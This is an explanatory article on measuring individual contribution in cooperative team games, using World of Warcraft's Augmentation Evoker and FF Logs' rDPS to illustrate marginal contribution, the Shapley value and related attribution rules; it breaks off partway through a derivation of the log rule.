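# Measuring individual contribution in cooperative team games

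## What counts as a player's contribution?

Measuring individual contribution means working out how much each member added to the team's result. The problem comes up in sport, video games, the division of profits and the training of artificial agents that act in groups. It is easy if every player scores alone and the scores add up. But some players make their allies more effective or stop opponents from acting, and their contribution is hard to measure because the score sheet records these effects under another player's name or not at all.

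A clear example is the Augmentation Evoker, a specialisation (a variant of a character class) that Blizzard added in July 2023 to *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which groups of players fight monsters together. The Evoker works mainly by strengthening allies. *What to Know About Augmentation Evoker* (Jereico, 2023) estimates that about 30% of its damage was direct and the other 70% came through bonuses to other players. Many players run damage meters, which rank group members by the damage they deal, and the meters listed that 70% under the allies' names. PC Gamer's *WoW's new specialisation deals damage by buffing everyone else* reports that other players saw a short bar beside the Evoker's name and removed the Evoker from the group for "low DPS" (damage per second). The evidence was screenshots from an Evoker community, so it is unclear how often this happened.

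Within weeks, by contrast, the top raiding teams generally wanted four Augmentation Evokers among their twenty players, according to PC Gamer's *WoW director says its most controversial new class specialization is OP* ("OP" means overpowered). The game's director, Ion Hazzikostas, said in the article that Blizzard had deliberately made the specialisation strong because it feared players would overlook a contribution they could not see. He conceded that it was too strong, so some of the demand came from that excess strength.

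Warcraft Logs, a website that analyses recordings of fights, reassigned most of the extra damage to the Evoker from the start. Blizzard added its own damage meter to the game in January 2026, but that July Hazzikostas acknowledged that it still credited Augmentation damage wrongly and promised a correction, according to Wowhead's *Game Informer Interview with Ion Hazzikostas* (2026).

### Five kinds of output

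A hypothetical fight with three players illustrates the different quantities that could count as a player's contribution. Alone, Bob would hit a monster for 100 points of damage. Mary and Alice do not attack, but each gives Bob a 10% damage bonus. The bonuses multiply, so he hits for 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 121 points.

*Recorded output* is what the score sheet or log lists under a player's name, including any part that allies made possible. Here it is 121 for Bob and 0 for Mary and Alice. *Own output* is what a player would have produced in the same situation without the particular help from allies being considered. Bob's own output is 100 with both bonuses removed and 110 with only Mary's removed.

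To go further one needs to know what other groups would have done. A *value function*, written v(S), gives the result that each possible subset S of the players would achieve. Three players form eight subsets, counting the empty one:

| Group S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Mary | 0 |
| Alice | 0 |
| Mary and Alice | 0 |
| Bob | 100 |
| Bob and Mary | 110 |
| Bob and Alice | 110 |
| Bob, Mary and Alice | 121 |

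Only the bottom row describes a fight that happened, and the other seven are hypothetical. In this example, we can calculate their results exactly because the rules of the game specify effects such as the 10% bonus. In basketball or football, an analyst has to estimate them, and much of the difficulty of real measures comes from that estimation.

*Enabled output* is the part of allies' output that would not have occurred without the player. Mary's is 121 − 110 = 11 points. If Alice had been absent, it would have been 110 − 100 = 10 points. The value of the same bonus on the same blow therefore depends on who else is helping.

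*Joint output* is output that exists only because two or more players acted together, so the facts alone don't determine any one player's share. Bob's blow includes 21 points of joint output: 10 that required Bob and Mary, 10 that required Bob and Alice, and 1 that required all three, because each bonus also enlarges the other. Mary's enabled output is the part of this joint output that required her. The rules of the game establish that 10 of the points needed both Bob and Mary, but not whether those 10 belong to Bob, who struck the blow, to Mary, who strengthened it, or half to each.

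*Prevented output* is what the opponents would have achieved if the player had not stopped them. Suppose the monster was also casting a spell that would have taken 40 points of health from Bob, and Alice interrupted it. Her prevented output is 40. The table above omits this because v counts only damage dealt to the monster, so choosing that v means deciding in advance that the interruption is worth nothing. The game's own meter lists interrupts and dispels (removals of harmful magic), according to Blizzard Watch's *How to activate and use the new built-in damage meter* (2026), so it would show one interrupt for Alice. But that count is still recorded output, and an interrupted spell adds one to it whether the spell would have killed Bob or barely hurt him.

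### How 121 points become 143

The most natural way to measure a player is to ask what the team would have lost without that player. This is the *marginal contribution*: the team's result with the player minus its result without the player, the rest of the group held fixed. Applied to Bob's blow it gives:

- Bob: 121 − 0 = 121
- Mary: 121 − 110 = 11
- Alice: 121 − 110 = 11

The three numbers sum to 143, although the team dealt only 121. Each number is correct by itself, since the team would have lost all 121 points without Bob and 11 without Mary, but adding them counts some points more than once. Bob's own 100 points are counted once. The 10 points that needed Bob and Mary are counted twice, because removing either player would have eliminated them, and so are the 10 that needed Bob and Alice. The single point that needed all three is counted three times. That makes 100 + 20 + 20 + 3 = 143.

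This double counting is the central difficulty of the subject. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls the same subtraction "counterfactual impact" and argues that it misleads when several parties share in a result. Scaling the three numbers down proportionally so that they sum to 121 gives Bob about 102.4 and each ally about 9.3. But the scaled numbers no longer measure what the team would have lost, and it is not obvious what they measure instead.

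Scaling also fails in the opposite case, where marginal contributions sum to too little. Suppose that, in the example of the interrupted spell, Mary was ready to interrupt it a moment later if Alice had not. Removing either player alone would not have changed the result, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. The result was worth 40 points of health, but two zeros cannot be scaled to sum to 40.

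Elections have the same structure. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, holds that each supporter of a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0 is less responsible for the victory than each supporter of one who wins by 6 to 5. This difference of degree is sensible, but marginal contribution makes it extreme. It gives each of the six supporters in the 6–5 election credit for the whole victory, because removing any one of them would produce a tie, so the credits sum to six victories. In the 11–0 election the credits sum to zero, because the candidate would still win if any one supporter were removed.

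Game theorists often require players' credits to sum to the team's total, a property they call *efficiency*. The best-known rule with this property is the Shapley value, which averages a player's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. Any such rule must divide the points that players produce jointly, and what happened in the game does not determine how to divide them.

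### Compared with what?

Marginal contribution compares Mary with an empty place, which is one of several possible *baselines*, the alternatives against which a contribution is measured. Suppose that an average player in Mary's role gives a 5% bonus, and that a replacement player, someone a team could find at short notice and little cost, gives 2%. Suppose also that Mary could have spent her turn hitting the monster for 15 points. Bob and Alice do the same as before in every row.

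| Baseline for Mary | Team's result under it | Mary's contribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 110 | 11 | What would the team lose by playing without her? |
| Average player | 115.5 | 5.5 | How much better is she than is usual in her role? |
| Replacement player | 112.2 | 8.8 | What would the team lose if it had to find a substitute? |
| Attacks instead | 125 | −4 | Was the bonus a good use of her turn? |

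The four numbers differ because they are answers to different questions, so none is a correction of another. People who argue about whether Mary is "really" worth 11 or 5.5 usually disagree about which question matters.

In his account of the Evoker's launch, Hazzikostas imagined a raid leader asking why anyone would take something unproven when a fire mage, a familiar damage dealer, gives known results. Because a raid has a limited number of places, the leader is using a replacement baseline, comparing the Evoker with another player who could take the same place. Hazzikostas's stated goal for later tuning was that inviting an Augmentation Evoker should help a group about as much as inviting a Devastation Evoker, the variant of the class that deals its damage directly. He therefore wanted an Augmentation Evoker's contribution to be near zero when measured against a Devastation Evoker, though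 it would still be large when measured against an empty place. A damage meter shows what is in the log without using any baseline, so players make their own comparison, usually with the longer bar above.

The first three rows of the table change who is on the team, so they measure a player's value *by presence*. The last row keeps the same people and changes what one of them did, so it measures value *by choice of action*. The two values can have opposite signs. Mary's presence added 11 points, but her choice lost the team 4. Conversely, a weak player can still choose the best of a poor set of options.

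An Evoker's choice between Augmentation and Devastation is itself such an action. In Warcraft Logs' *Augmentation Evoker Interview with Graham Berger*, Berger, a designer at Blizzard, describes players who knowingly accept a smaller number on their own meter to increase their allies' numbers. Whether this is a good trade depends on the allies. Jereico advised that an Evoker among poorly equipped players might do better to play Devastation. Giving those players bonuses would still help the group, but less than attacking would.

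Value by choice also depends on when one judges it. If Bob's blow had only an even chance of landing, Mary's bonus was worth 5.5 points on average when she gave it. Judged afterwards, the same decision is worth 11 points if the blow landed and nothing if it missed.

### What the number is for

People measure contribution for at least four purposes: to explain a past result, to predict future ones, to pay people and to train a learner. A single measure may not suit all four.

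Philosophers have reached a similar view. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work; another put in most of the hours, on tasks that anybody could have done; and a third wrote most of the words. The first ranks highest by necessity, since the paper might not have existed without the idea. The second perhaps ranks highest by sufficiency, which is how close a cause comes to bringing about the effect by itself. The third ranks highest by word count. Baron and colleagues respond to the question of who contributed more by asking "contributed more what?", and they deny that causation itself comes in degrees.

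Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) disagree. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, they draw on a large psychological literature to argue that people do think of causes in degrees, and that degrees help scientists pick out the causes that matter. Baron and colleagues doubt that the evidence shows this much, because people who give middling ratings in these experiments also tend to be less confident, so their ratings may reflect uncertainty. The dispute matters little for team games, since both sides accept graded quantities such as necessity and disagree about whether any of them should be called a degree of causation. Either way, anyone who publishes a contribution score has to say which quantity it measures.

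An *explanation* of a past result concerns what happened on that occasion, including luck, and it can leave joint output undivided. "Ten of the points needed both Bob and Mary" is a good explanation. A win is harder to divide than damage, because damage comes in amounts and one can ask how much of it would have been missing without Mary. Baron and colleagues make the same point about a death with two causes, where it seems wrong to say that one person caused more of the death than the other. An analyst who wants to divide a win usually has to replace it with a graded quantity first, such as the team's chance of winning at each moment.

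For *prediction*, the useful figure is Mary's 10% bonus rather than the 11 points, because the bonus is what she takes to her next team. If she supported an ally who hits for 200, again with Alice's help, it would be worth 22 points. Blizzard's designers had to allow for this dependence on allies. In raids the Evoker mostly strengthens damage dealers, but in a five-player dungeon two of the four allies are a healer and a tank, whose job is to absorb the monsters' attacks. Berger said that Blizzard had therefore made the main bonuses 40% more effective outside raids. Jereico's forecast of about 180,000 damage per second assumed the best equipment, ideal timing by everyone and well-chosen allies, so a forecast for an ordinary group would need different numbers.

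*Payment* from a fixed prize requires the adding-up property, because a chest of 121 coins can't cover payments of 143. A salary is different because the club can hire a replacement. If it could find a substitute with a 2% bonus, it would lose 8.8 points by letting Mary go, so it would have no reason to pay her for 11.

*Training* needs value by choice. Suppose a program plays Mary's part and adjusts its behaviour to raise some reward. Marginal contribution works well as that reward. The program gets 121 − 110 = 11 for giving the bonus and 125 − 110 = 15 for attacking. The 110 is what Bob and Alice would achieve without Mary, so her actions can't change it. As long as the other two play as before, anything that raises her reward raises the team's result by the same amount. The program learns to attack, and the team gains 4 points. Because of double counting, the three players' rewards would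 sum to more than the team's total, but this does no harm because no learner has to add them up.

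## How can output that several players produced together be divided?

Learning programs can train on rewards that count some points twice, but three players dividing a chest of 121 coins need credits that sum to 121. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, meets this requirement. It still uses marginal contribution, but the players join the team one at a time, and each player's credit is the change in the team's result when that player joins. The credits therefore always sum to the full team's result.

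How much a player adds depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a group that forms at random. Three players can join in six orders, and for Bob's boosted blow these give:

| Order of joining | Bob | Mary | Alice |
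|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Mary, Alice | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| Bob, Alice, Mary | 100 | 11 | 10 |
| Mary, Bob, Alice | 110 | 0 | 11 |
| Alice, Bob, Mary | 110 | 11 | 0 |
| Mary, Alice, Bob | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, Mary, Bob | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **110.33** | **5.33** | **5.33** |

Mary adds nothing if she joins before Bob, because there is no blow to strengthen. She adds 10 points if only Bob has joined before her, and 11 if both Bob and Alice have.

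For larger teams it is quicker to group the orders in which a player joins the same people. The formula, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, is:

credit of player i = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that contains player i. The team has n players, s of them in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which the other members of S join before player i and everybody else joins afterwards. For Mary it is 1/6 when she joins Bob alone and 1/3 when she joins Bob and Alice, so her credit is 10/6 + 11/3 = 5.33.

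Averaging also corrects marginal contributions that sum to too little. When either Alice or Mary could interrupt the spell, whoever joins first adds 40 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 20. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters gets a sixth of the victory, and in one won by 11 to 0, each supporter gets an eleventh. The credits sum to one victory in both elections. The smaller shares in the 11 to 0 election fit Halpern's judgement that its supporters are less responsible.

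The interrupted spell also shows a limitation. Mary gets 20 points of credit although Alice cast the interrupt and Mary only stood ready, because the value function lists what each group could have achieved and leaves out who did the work.

A player with a small recorded figure can have a large Shapley value for the same reason. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) considers a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 48 each and four parties hold one each. A majority needs 51 votes, so neither large party can govern without help. The Shapley value gives each one-seat party a tenth of the total power and each large party three tenths.

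### Four axioms and one rule

Many rules produce credits that sum to 121. The usual argument for this one is that no other rule meets four requirements, or axioms, which Serrano states roughly as follows:

- *Adding up* (efficiency): the credits sum to the full team's result.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- *Zero for a dummy*: a player who never changes any group's result gets nothing.
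- *Additivity*: if one adds the results of two games to make a single game, each player's credit in it is the sum of that player's credits in the two.

To see why these leave only one rule, it helps to return to the pieces that make up the 121 points. The economist John Harsanyi introduced a general way of finding such pieces in 1959. A group's *Harsanyi dividend* is the part of its result that no smaller group within it accounts for. One starts with single players and works upwards:

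- Bob alone: 100
- Mary alone and Alice alone: 0 each
- Bob and Mary: 110 − 100 − 0 = 10
- Bob and Alice: 110 − 100 − 0 = 10
- Mary and Alice: 0
- All three: 121 − 100 − 10 − 10 = 1

The dividends sum to 121. The proof in Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, treats every dividend as a small game of its own. Take the game in which Bob and Mary together produce 10 points and nothing else happens. Alice never changes the result, so she gets zero. Bob and Mary each add 10 if the other is present and nothing otherwise, so symmetry gives them equal credit. The credits must add up to 10, so each gets 5. The same reasoning gives Bob the whole of his 100 and divides the last point into three. Since every value function breaks down into dividends in exactly one way, additivity then fixes all the credits:

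- Bob: 100 + 5 + 5 + 0.33 = 110.33
- Mary: 5 + 0.33 = 5.33
- Alice: 5 + 0.33 = 5.33

These credits equal the averages over the six orders. Dividends always give the same credits as averaging over orders, so the orders are only a device for calculation. This answers a common complaint about the Shapley value, that players do not really join a team in random order. In the fight itself, for example, both bonuses came before the blow.

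Additivity is harder to defend than the other axioms. Serrano thinks it has the least normative content of the four and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. It is somewhat easier to defend in a team game, since a player's credit for an evening of two fights ought to be the sum of the credits for each. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, to divide the output of one game, the axioms need to hold only for that game, the smaller games that its subgroups would play, and the sums and differences of these, rather than for all conceivable games.

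### Young's derivation from monotonicity

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, keeps adding up and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a player's credit not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these three requirements.

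It follows from the principle that a player's credit can depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. If they are the same in two games, the credit may not fall in going from either game to the other, so it must be equal in both. This is enough to work out Mary's credit without ever adding two games together:

1. Start with a game in which only the full trio produces anything, and it produces 1 point. The three players are symmetric, so each gets 1/3.
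2. Now let Bob and Mary produce 10 points as a pair, so that the trio produces 11. Alice still adds 1 point to the pair and nothing to any other group. Her contributions have not changed, so she keeps her 1/3. Bob and Mary are symmetric and divide the remaining 10.67, which gives them 5.33 each.
3. Finally, restore Bob's own 100 points and the 10 that he produces with Alice. Mary's contributions are the same as in step 2: 10 when she joins Bob, 11 when she joins Bob and Alice, and nothing otherwise. She therefore keeps 5.33.

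Alice gets 5.33 by the same argument, and Bob gets the remaining 110.33 because the shares must add up to the total. Young's general proof extends this procedure to any number of dividends.

The principle rules out the shortcut of scaling marginal contributions down until they sum to the total, which gave Mary about 9.3. Suppose Alice also had a pet that dealt 50 points of damage, unaffected by either bonus. Mary would add the same amount as before, but the team's total would be 171 and the marginal contributions would sum to 193, so scaling would raise her credit to about 9.7. The Shapley value gives Mary 5.33 with or without the pet.

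Young's *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) supports using the Shapley value where the underlying game keeps changing, as in the division of shared costs, because a player's credit never falls if she adds at least as much to every group as before. Online games also change often. If Blizzard raised Mary's bonus from 10% to 12%, she would add more to every group that includes Bob, and a measure that lowered her credit would be hard to justify to her.

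### Equal division is a convention

The dividends only describe the value function. Dividing each one equally among the players who were necessary for it, as the Shapley value does, is a judgement about fairness. Symmetry requires this equal division because the value function does not distinguish Bob from Mary within the 10 points that needed both. They had different roles and may also have differed in effort, skill or risk, but v(S) includes none of these differences.

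There is still an argument for equal division. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total and any two players would each lose the same amount if the other left. If Mary left, Bob and Alice would divide 110 points, and Bob's credit would fall from 110.33 to 105. If Bob left, Mary's would fall from 5.33 to zero. Each loses 5.33, so neither can claim to give the other more than they get back. This is a good reason for equal division when the two are bargaining over money, but a less persuasive reason to think that Mary produced half of what they made together.

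*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) surveys rules that keep the dividends but divide them unequally. If Bob has a weight of 3 and each ally has a weight of 1, Bob gets three quarters of the dividend from each pair he is in and three fifths of the trio's. His credit is then 115.6 points, and each ally's is 2.7. Averaging what each player adds over random joining orders gives the same credits if players with larger weights tend to join later. If Bob always joins last, he gets all 121 points, as he would on an ordinary damage meter. If he always joins first, he gets 100 and his allies share 21. Warcraft Logs' treatment of the Evoker is nearer to the case where Bob joins first.

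A larger weight can also reduce a player's share. This happens when players duplicate each other's abilities, which makes their joint dividend negative. In the interrupted spell, Mary and Alice could each have saved 40 points alone but still save only 40 together, so the pair's dividend is 40 − 40 − 40 = −40. If Mary has a weight of 3 and Alice a weight of 1, Mary bears three quarters of that loss and ends with 10 points of credit, while Alice ends with 30. Dehez calls this embarrassing, since people usually read the weights as importance.

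### Other rules on the same numbers

Some rules do not divide the dividends at all, or drop the requirement that credits add up. Applied to Bob's blow they give:

| Rule | Bob | Mary | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40.33 | 40.33 | 40.33 | 121 |
| In proportion to stand-alone output | 121 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| Stand-alone output plus an equal share of the rest | 107 | 7 | 7 | 121 |
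| Shapley value | 110.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 121 |
| Banzhaf value | 110.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 120.75 |
| Core | 100 to 121 | 0 to 11 | 0 to 11 | 121 |

*Equal shares* need no value function, but they would reward a player who did nothing. Dividing *in proportion to stand-alone output* fails to credit supporters: neither Mary nor Alice can hurt the monster alone, so Bob would get everything. Giving each player their stand-alone output and dividing the other 21 points equally avoids this, but it ignores what groups of intermediate size can produce. If Mary's bonus had produced all 21 points and Alice had added nothing, Alice would still get 7.

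The *Banzhaf value* also averages marginal contributions, but it gives equal weight to every possible group of other players, as if a coin toss decided whether each of them turned up. Mary adds 0 points when she joins nobody, 10 when she joins Bob, 0 when she joins Alice and 11 when she joins both, which averages 5.25. The three players' credits sum to 120.75, a quarter of a point less than the team's total, because each player gets only a quarter of the trio's dividend of 1 point. In other games, the credits can exceed the total.

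When two players are merged into one, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their separate values. Nowak's *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* characterises the Banzhaf value by combining this property with symmetry, zero for a dummy player and Young's idea that only a player's own contributions matter. For example, Bob and Mary's Banzhaf values add up to 115.5, and they also get 115.5 if they count as a single player. The Shapley value gives the merged player 115.5 too, but it gives the two a total of 115.67 when they are counted separately. The Banzhaf value may therefore be convenient for an analyst who is unsure whether to count a hunter and the hunter's pet as one player or two, but it does not suit someone with 121 coins to pay out, because Banzhaf values need not add up to the total.

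The *core* is the set of divisions that add up to the total and give every group at least what it could produce by itself, so no group has a reason to reject them. Bob must get at least 100. Bob and Mary must together get at least 110, which leaves at most 11 for Alice, and the same reasoning limits Mary to 11. Equal shares are outside the core because Bob would do better alone. Dehez explains that when no dividend is negative, as here, the core consists of exactly the possible ways of dividing the dividends. It includes both the ordinary damage meter's 121, 0 and 0 and a division of 100, 11 and 10, so it doesn't determine how Bob and Mary should split their 10 points.

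In other games, no division is acceptable to every group. Serrano's example has three players, any two of whom can win a prize by majority vote. Under any division, some pair gets less than the whole prize and could vote to take all of it. The interrupted spell is similar, because 40 points are not enough to give Mary and Alice 40 each. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of which agreements will last when groups are free to leave, and the Shapley value as a standard of fair division. The prediction is relevant to a guild dividing treasure, because a dissatisfied group can go and hunt by itself. It is less relevant to a damage table, because players cannot leave and take their points with them.

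### When some players cannot work together directly

The discussion so far has assumed that any group of players can cooperate. In 1977, Myerson proposed a version of the Shapley value for teams in which players can cooperate only through a network of links. If the links don't connect everyone in a group, directly or through other members, the group splits into connected parts, and its result is the sum of what the parts achieve separately. The *Myerson value* is the Shapley value calculated from these revised results.

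Suppose that Alice's magic can reach Bob only through Mary, so that the links form the chain Bob–Mary–Alice. All three still deal 121 points, and Bob and Mary still deal 110. But Bob and Alice without Mary are now two separate players who deal 100 and 0. The dividend of that pair disappears, and the trio's rises from 1 to 11:

- Bob: 100 + 5 + 3.67 = 108.67
- Mary: 5 + 3.67 = 8.67
- Alice: 3.67

Mary's credit has risen from 5.33 to 8.67, although her own bonus is the same, because Alice's bonus now also depends on Mary. A footballer who passes the ball between two teammates who could not otherwise reach each other has a similar role, which a record of goals and final passes would not include.

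Myerson's justification is that removing a link should reduce the shares of the two players it joined by the same amount. Cutting the link between Mary and Alice leaves Bob with 105, Mary with 5 and Alice with nothing, so Mary and Alice each lose 3.67. The Myerson value is the only rule that has this property and divides each connected part's result fully among its members. However, the method represents a network rather crudely. The three players produce 121 whether they form a chain or each has a direct link to the others, so the method cannot account for help that arrives late or weakened because it passed through another player.

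### Teams that never played

For most real teams, an analyst has to estimate much of v(S). A basketball club can observe how its line-ups perform, but not how its point guard would do alone against five opponents. Errors in these estimates affect the credits. If the analyst estimates that Bob and Mary would deal 113 points without Alice, when the true figure is 110, Bob and Mary each gain 0.5 points of credit and Alice loses 1. The largest error is in the credit of the player who was not in the misjudged group. The credits still sum to 121, so checking the total would not detect the mistake.

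The analyst can simulate the groups that never played or estimate their results statistically from the teams that did. Either may work well, but the credits are only as good as the model used, and the axioms don't make that model more accurate.

Some groups could not play at all, because the rules require a full team or because the group would lose at once. Entering zero for these groups can change how credit is divided. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the extreme case, in which only the complete team achieves anything. Everyone is then essential, and each player's marginal contribution is the whole result. If the game admitted only groups of three and all smaller groups were entered as zero, the Shapley value would give Bob, Mary and Alice 40.33 each. Mary's credit would rise from 5.33 to 40.33 because of the zeros entered for teams that nobody could field.

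A better reply is to fill the empty places with average players, so that every group in the calculation is a full team of three. Let v(S) be the result of the players in S together with average players in the other roles, and suppose that an average striker hits for 80 and an average supporter gives a 5% boost. Three average players deal 80 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 88.2 points, which leaves 32.8 of the 121 points to divide. The Shapley value gives Bob 23.12 and each ally 4.84. Bob's credit is now about five times Mary's instead of about twenty times, because an average striker would also do much of what he does. These credits are sensible for a club choosing players, but they no longer divide the full 121 points.

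Another objection is that a team without one of its players would reorganise. In basketball, the remaining players would take different shots, and their opponents would defend differently. Shapley's definition allows for this in principle, since v(S) is what a group can be sure of winning with its best available play, whatever the other players do. But this can give players credit for things they did not do. Mary could have attacked for 15 points instead of strengthening Bob. If each smaller group makes the best use of her and the full team's result stays at 121, the credits become 103.67 for Bob, 13.67 for Mary and 3.67 for Alice. Most of Mary's credit now comes from an attack she never made. The 4 points the team lost by her choice appear as a negative dividend for the trio, which all three players share equally.

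If the smaller groups instead keep the roles they had in the full team, v(S) describes the actual fight more closely but underestimates what those groups could do. The first approach is better suited to deciding whether to keep Mary. I think fixed roles explain the blow that landed better than alternatives nobody tried.

### Too many groups to calculate

A team of n players has 2ⁿ possible groups, or 8 for three players, 1,048,576 for a raid of twenty and more than a trillion for forty.

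Sometimes the structure of the game makes most of these results unnecessary. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord, whose field yields nothing without labour, and several identical peasants with no land. The landlord's credit is the average of the harvests with no peasants, one peasant, two peasants, and so on. Bob is in the landlord's position. With two supporters, his credit is the average of 100, 110 and 121, or 110.33. With nineteen supporters who each add 10%, the blow is worth about 611.6 points, of which Bob gets 286.4 and each supporter 17.1. The calculation needs only twenty results, because only the number of supporters present matters.

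When players differ, one can sample. The Shapley value is an average over orders, and a random sample can estimate an average without covering every case:

1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
2. Let them join one at a time, and record how much each one adds.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, and average what each player added.

One shuffle of a twenty-player raid uses at most twenty values of v(S) and gives every player a figure. The figures from each shuffle sum to the team's result, so the averages do too. In the example with nineteen supporters, a thousand shuffles would estimate Bob's credit of 286.4 with a typical error of about 5 points, and a supporter's 17.1 with an error of about 0.6. This takes at most 20,000 evaluations, rather than one for each of over a million possible groups. Halving the error takes four times as many shuffles. A thousand shuffles are enough to distinguish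 Bob from a supporter, but not to reliably rank two supporters whose true credits differ by a few tenths of a point.

Sampling takes little computation only if v(S) is easy to compute for any group S, as it is for a program that contains the game's rules. In teams of language-model agents, each evaluation may mean running the whole team again. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to the resources these reruns require and point out that removing one agent can change what the remaining agents write.

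## How do game logs credit damage that allies deal under a player's buffs?

The worked example of Bob's 121-point blow comes from FF Logs' *A Guide to rDPS, aDPS and nDPS*. FF Logs is a website that analyses recordings of fights in *Final Fantasy XIV*, an online game in which parties of eight players fight monsters. A *buff* is a temporary effect that strengthens a character, such as the 10% bonuses from Mary and Alice. An *external* buff is one that another player supplies.

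The site used to rank players by plain damage per second (DPS), the damage recorded under a player's name divided by the length of the fight. In 2019 the Shadowbringers expansion added the Dancer, a job (the game's word for a character class) that gives powerful buffs to a single partner. One buff, Devilment, adds 20 percentage points to the partner's chance of a critical hit, according to AkhMorning, a reference site for the game's formulas. Players with a Dancer's help soon dominated the top rankings, and DPS no longer showed how well they had played.

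### Four corrected versions of DPS

FF Logs introduced new measures to deal with this, and added cDPS at players' request with the next expansion, Endwalker, according to Archon's *A Guide to rDPS, nDPS, aDPS and cDPS*. The definitions are:

- **rDPS** (raid-contributing) = DPS − damage gained from others' buffs + damage given to others by the player's own buffs
- **nDPS** (neutral) = DPS − damage gained from others' buffs
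- **aDPS** (adjusted) = DPS − damage gained from certain single-target buffs
- **cDPS** (combined) = DPS − damage gained from certain single-target buffs + damage given to others by the player's own buffs

Suppose that Mary's buff is one of those single-target buffs, while Alice's reaches the whole party. If Bob's blow is the only one in the fight, the measures give the following, in points of damage:

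| Measure | Bob | Mary | Alice | Total | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 121 | 0 | 0 | 121 | What does the log list under each name? |
| nDPS | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | How well did the player attack, help aside? |
| rDPS | 100 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 121 | How much damage did the player bring to the group? |
| aDPS | 110.5 | 0 | 0 | 110.5 | How well did the player time attacks to party-wide buffs? |
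| cDPS | 110.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 131.5 | How much did the player gain from party-wide buffs and give through their own? |

DPS is a player's recorded output, and nDPS is that output with the effect of every external buff removed. Of the four corrected measures, only rDPS divides the party's damage exactly, because it adds to one player whatever it subtracts from another. The cDPS figures add up to more than the party's total because Alice's 10.5 points are counted under both her name and Bob's. This is acceptable for comparing the strength of different jobs, which is the use Archon suggests, but cDPS can't be used to divide the total among players.

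### Dividing a blow between several buffs

Damage buffs multiply one another, as AkhMorning's *Damage & Healing* sets out, so FF Logs needs a rule for the points that two buffs produce together. For percentage bonuses, the rule has these steps:

1. Multiply the external buffs' multipliers, m₁ to mₙ, to get the total multiplier M.
2. Work out the damage that the buffs added to the recorded damage N. This is L = N − N/M.
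3. Give the player who supplied buff i the share L × log(mᵢ) / log(M).

For Bob's blow, M is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and L is 121 − 100 = 21. The two buffs are equally strong, so Mary and Alice get 10.5 each. A buff counts if it is active when the game calculates the damage, a moment that Icy Veins' *How to Read Damage Dealt Analytics in FFXIV* calls the "snapshot". The damage takes effect slightly later, so a buff can add to a blow that lands after the buff expires.

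The Shapley value gave each ally 5.33 points, but FF Logs gives the buffers all 21 points of joint output, as if Bob always joined first. This suits a ranking of attackers, since Bob gets 100 whether or not his allies have good buffs, but it also means his skill in using those buffs adds nothing to his rDPS.

The logarithms matter only when the buffs differ in strength. Suppose Mary gives 10% and Alice 20% on a blow that would otherwise deal 100. The blow deals 100 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 132, and there are 32 points to divide:

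| Rule | Mary (10%) | Alice (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the percentages | 10.67 | 21.33 |
| Shapley split between the two buffs | 11 | 21 |
| Log rule | 10.99 | 21.01 |

The Shapley split here treats Bob's 100 points as fixed and averages each buff's contribution over the two orders in which the buffs could be applied. Mary's buff adds 10 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so she is credited with 11.

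FF Logs chose logarithms so that credit would not depend on whether the game grants a bonus as one buff or several. Two successive buffs of 4.88% have the same effect as one of 10%, and the log rule gives them the same total credit. Dividing credit in proportion to the percentages would give the pair 10.50 points instead of 10.67. The Shapley split also changes when a buff is divided. If Alice's 20% came as two buffs of about 9.54%, Mary's credit would fall from 11 to 10.98, although the blow and her own buff had not changed. These differences are tiny, but if each share is proportional to some continuous function of the buff's multiplier, only the logarithm avoids them. The function's value for a combined buff must equal the sum of its values for the parts, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

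### Deriving the log rule

The same rule follows from the Aumann–Shapley method, an extension of the Shapley value that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, although FF Logs does not rely on this argument. The method raises all the buffs together from zero to full strength in very small steps and credits each buff with the increase it causes at each step. The original Shapley value instead adds each buff whole, in every possible order.

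Let t measure progress from 0 to 1, and let buff i have the multiplier mᵢᵗ at stage t. Write B for the damage without buffs, so B = N/M. Then:

1. At stage t the blow deals B × Mᵗ. This is B at the start and N at the end.
2. A small step dt adds B × Mᵗ × log(M) × dt, using natural logarithms. Since log(M) is the sum of the separate log(mᵢ), the part due to buff i is B × Mᵗ × log(mᵢ) × dt.
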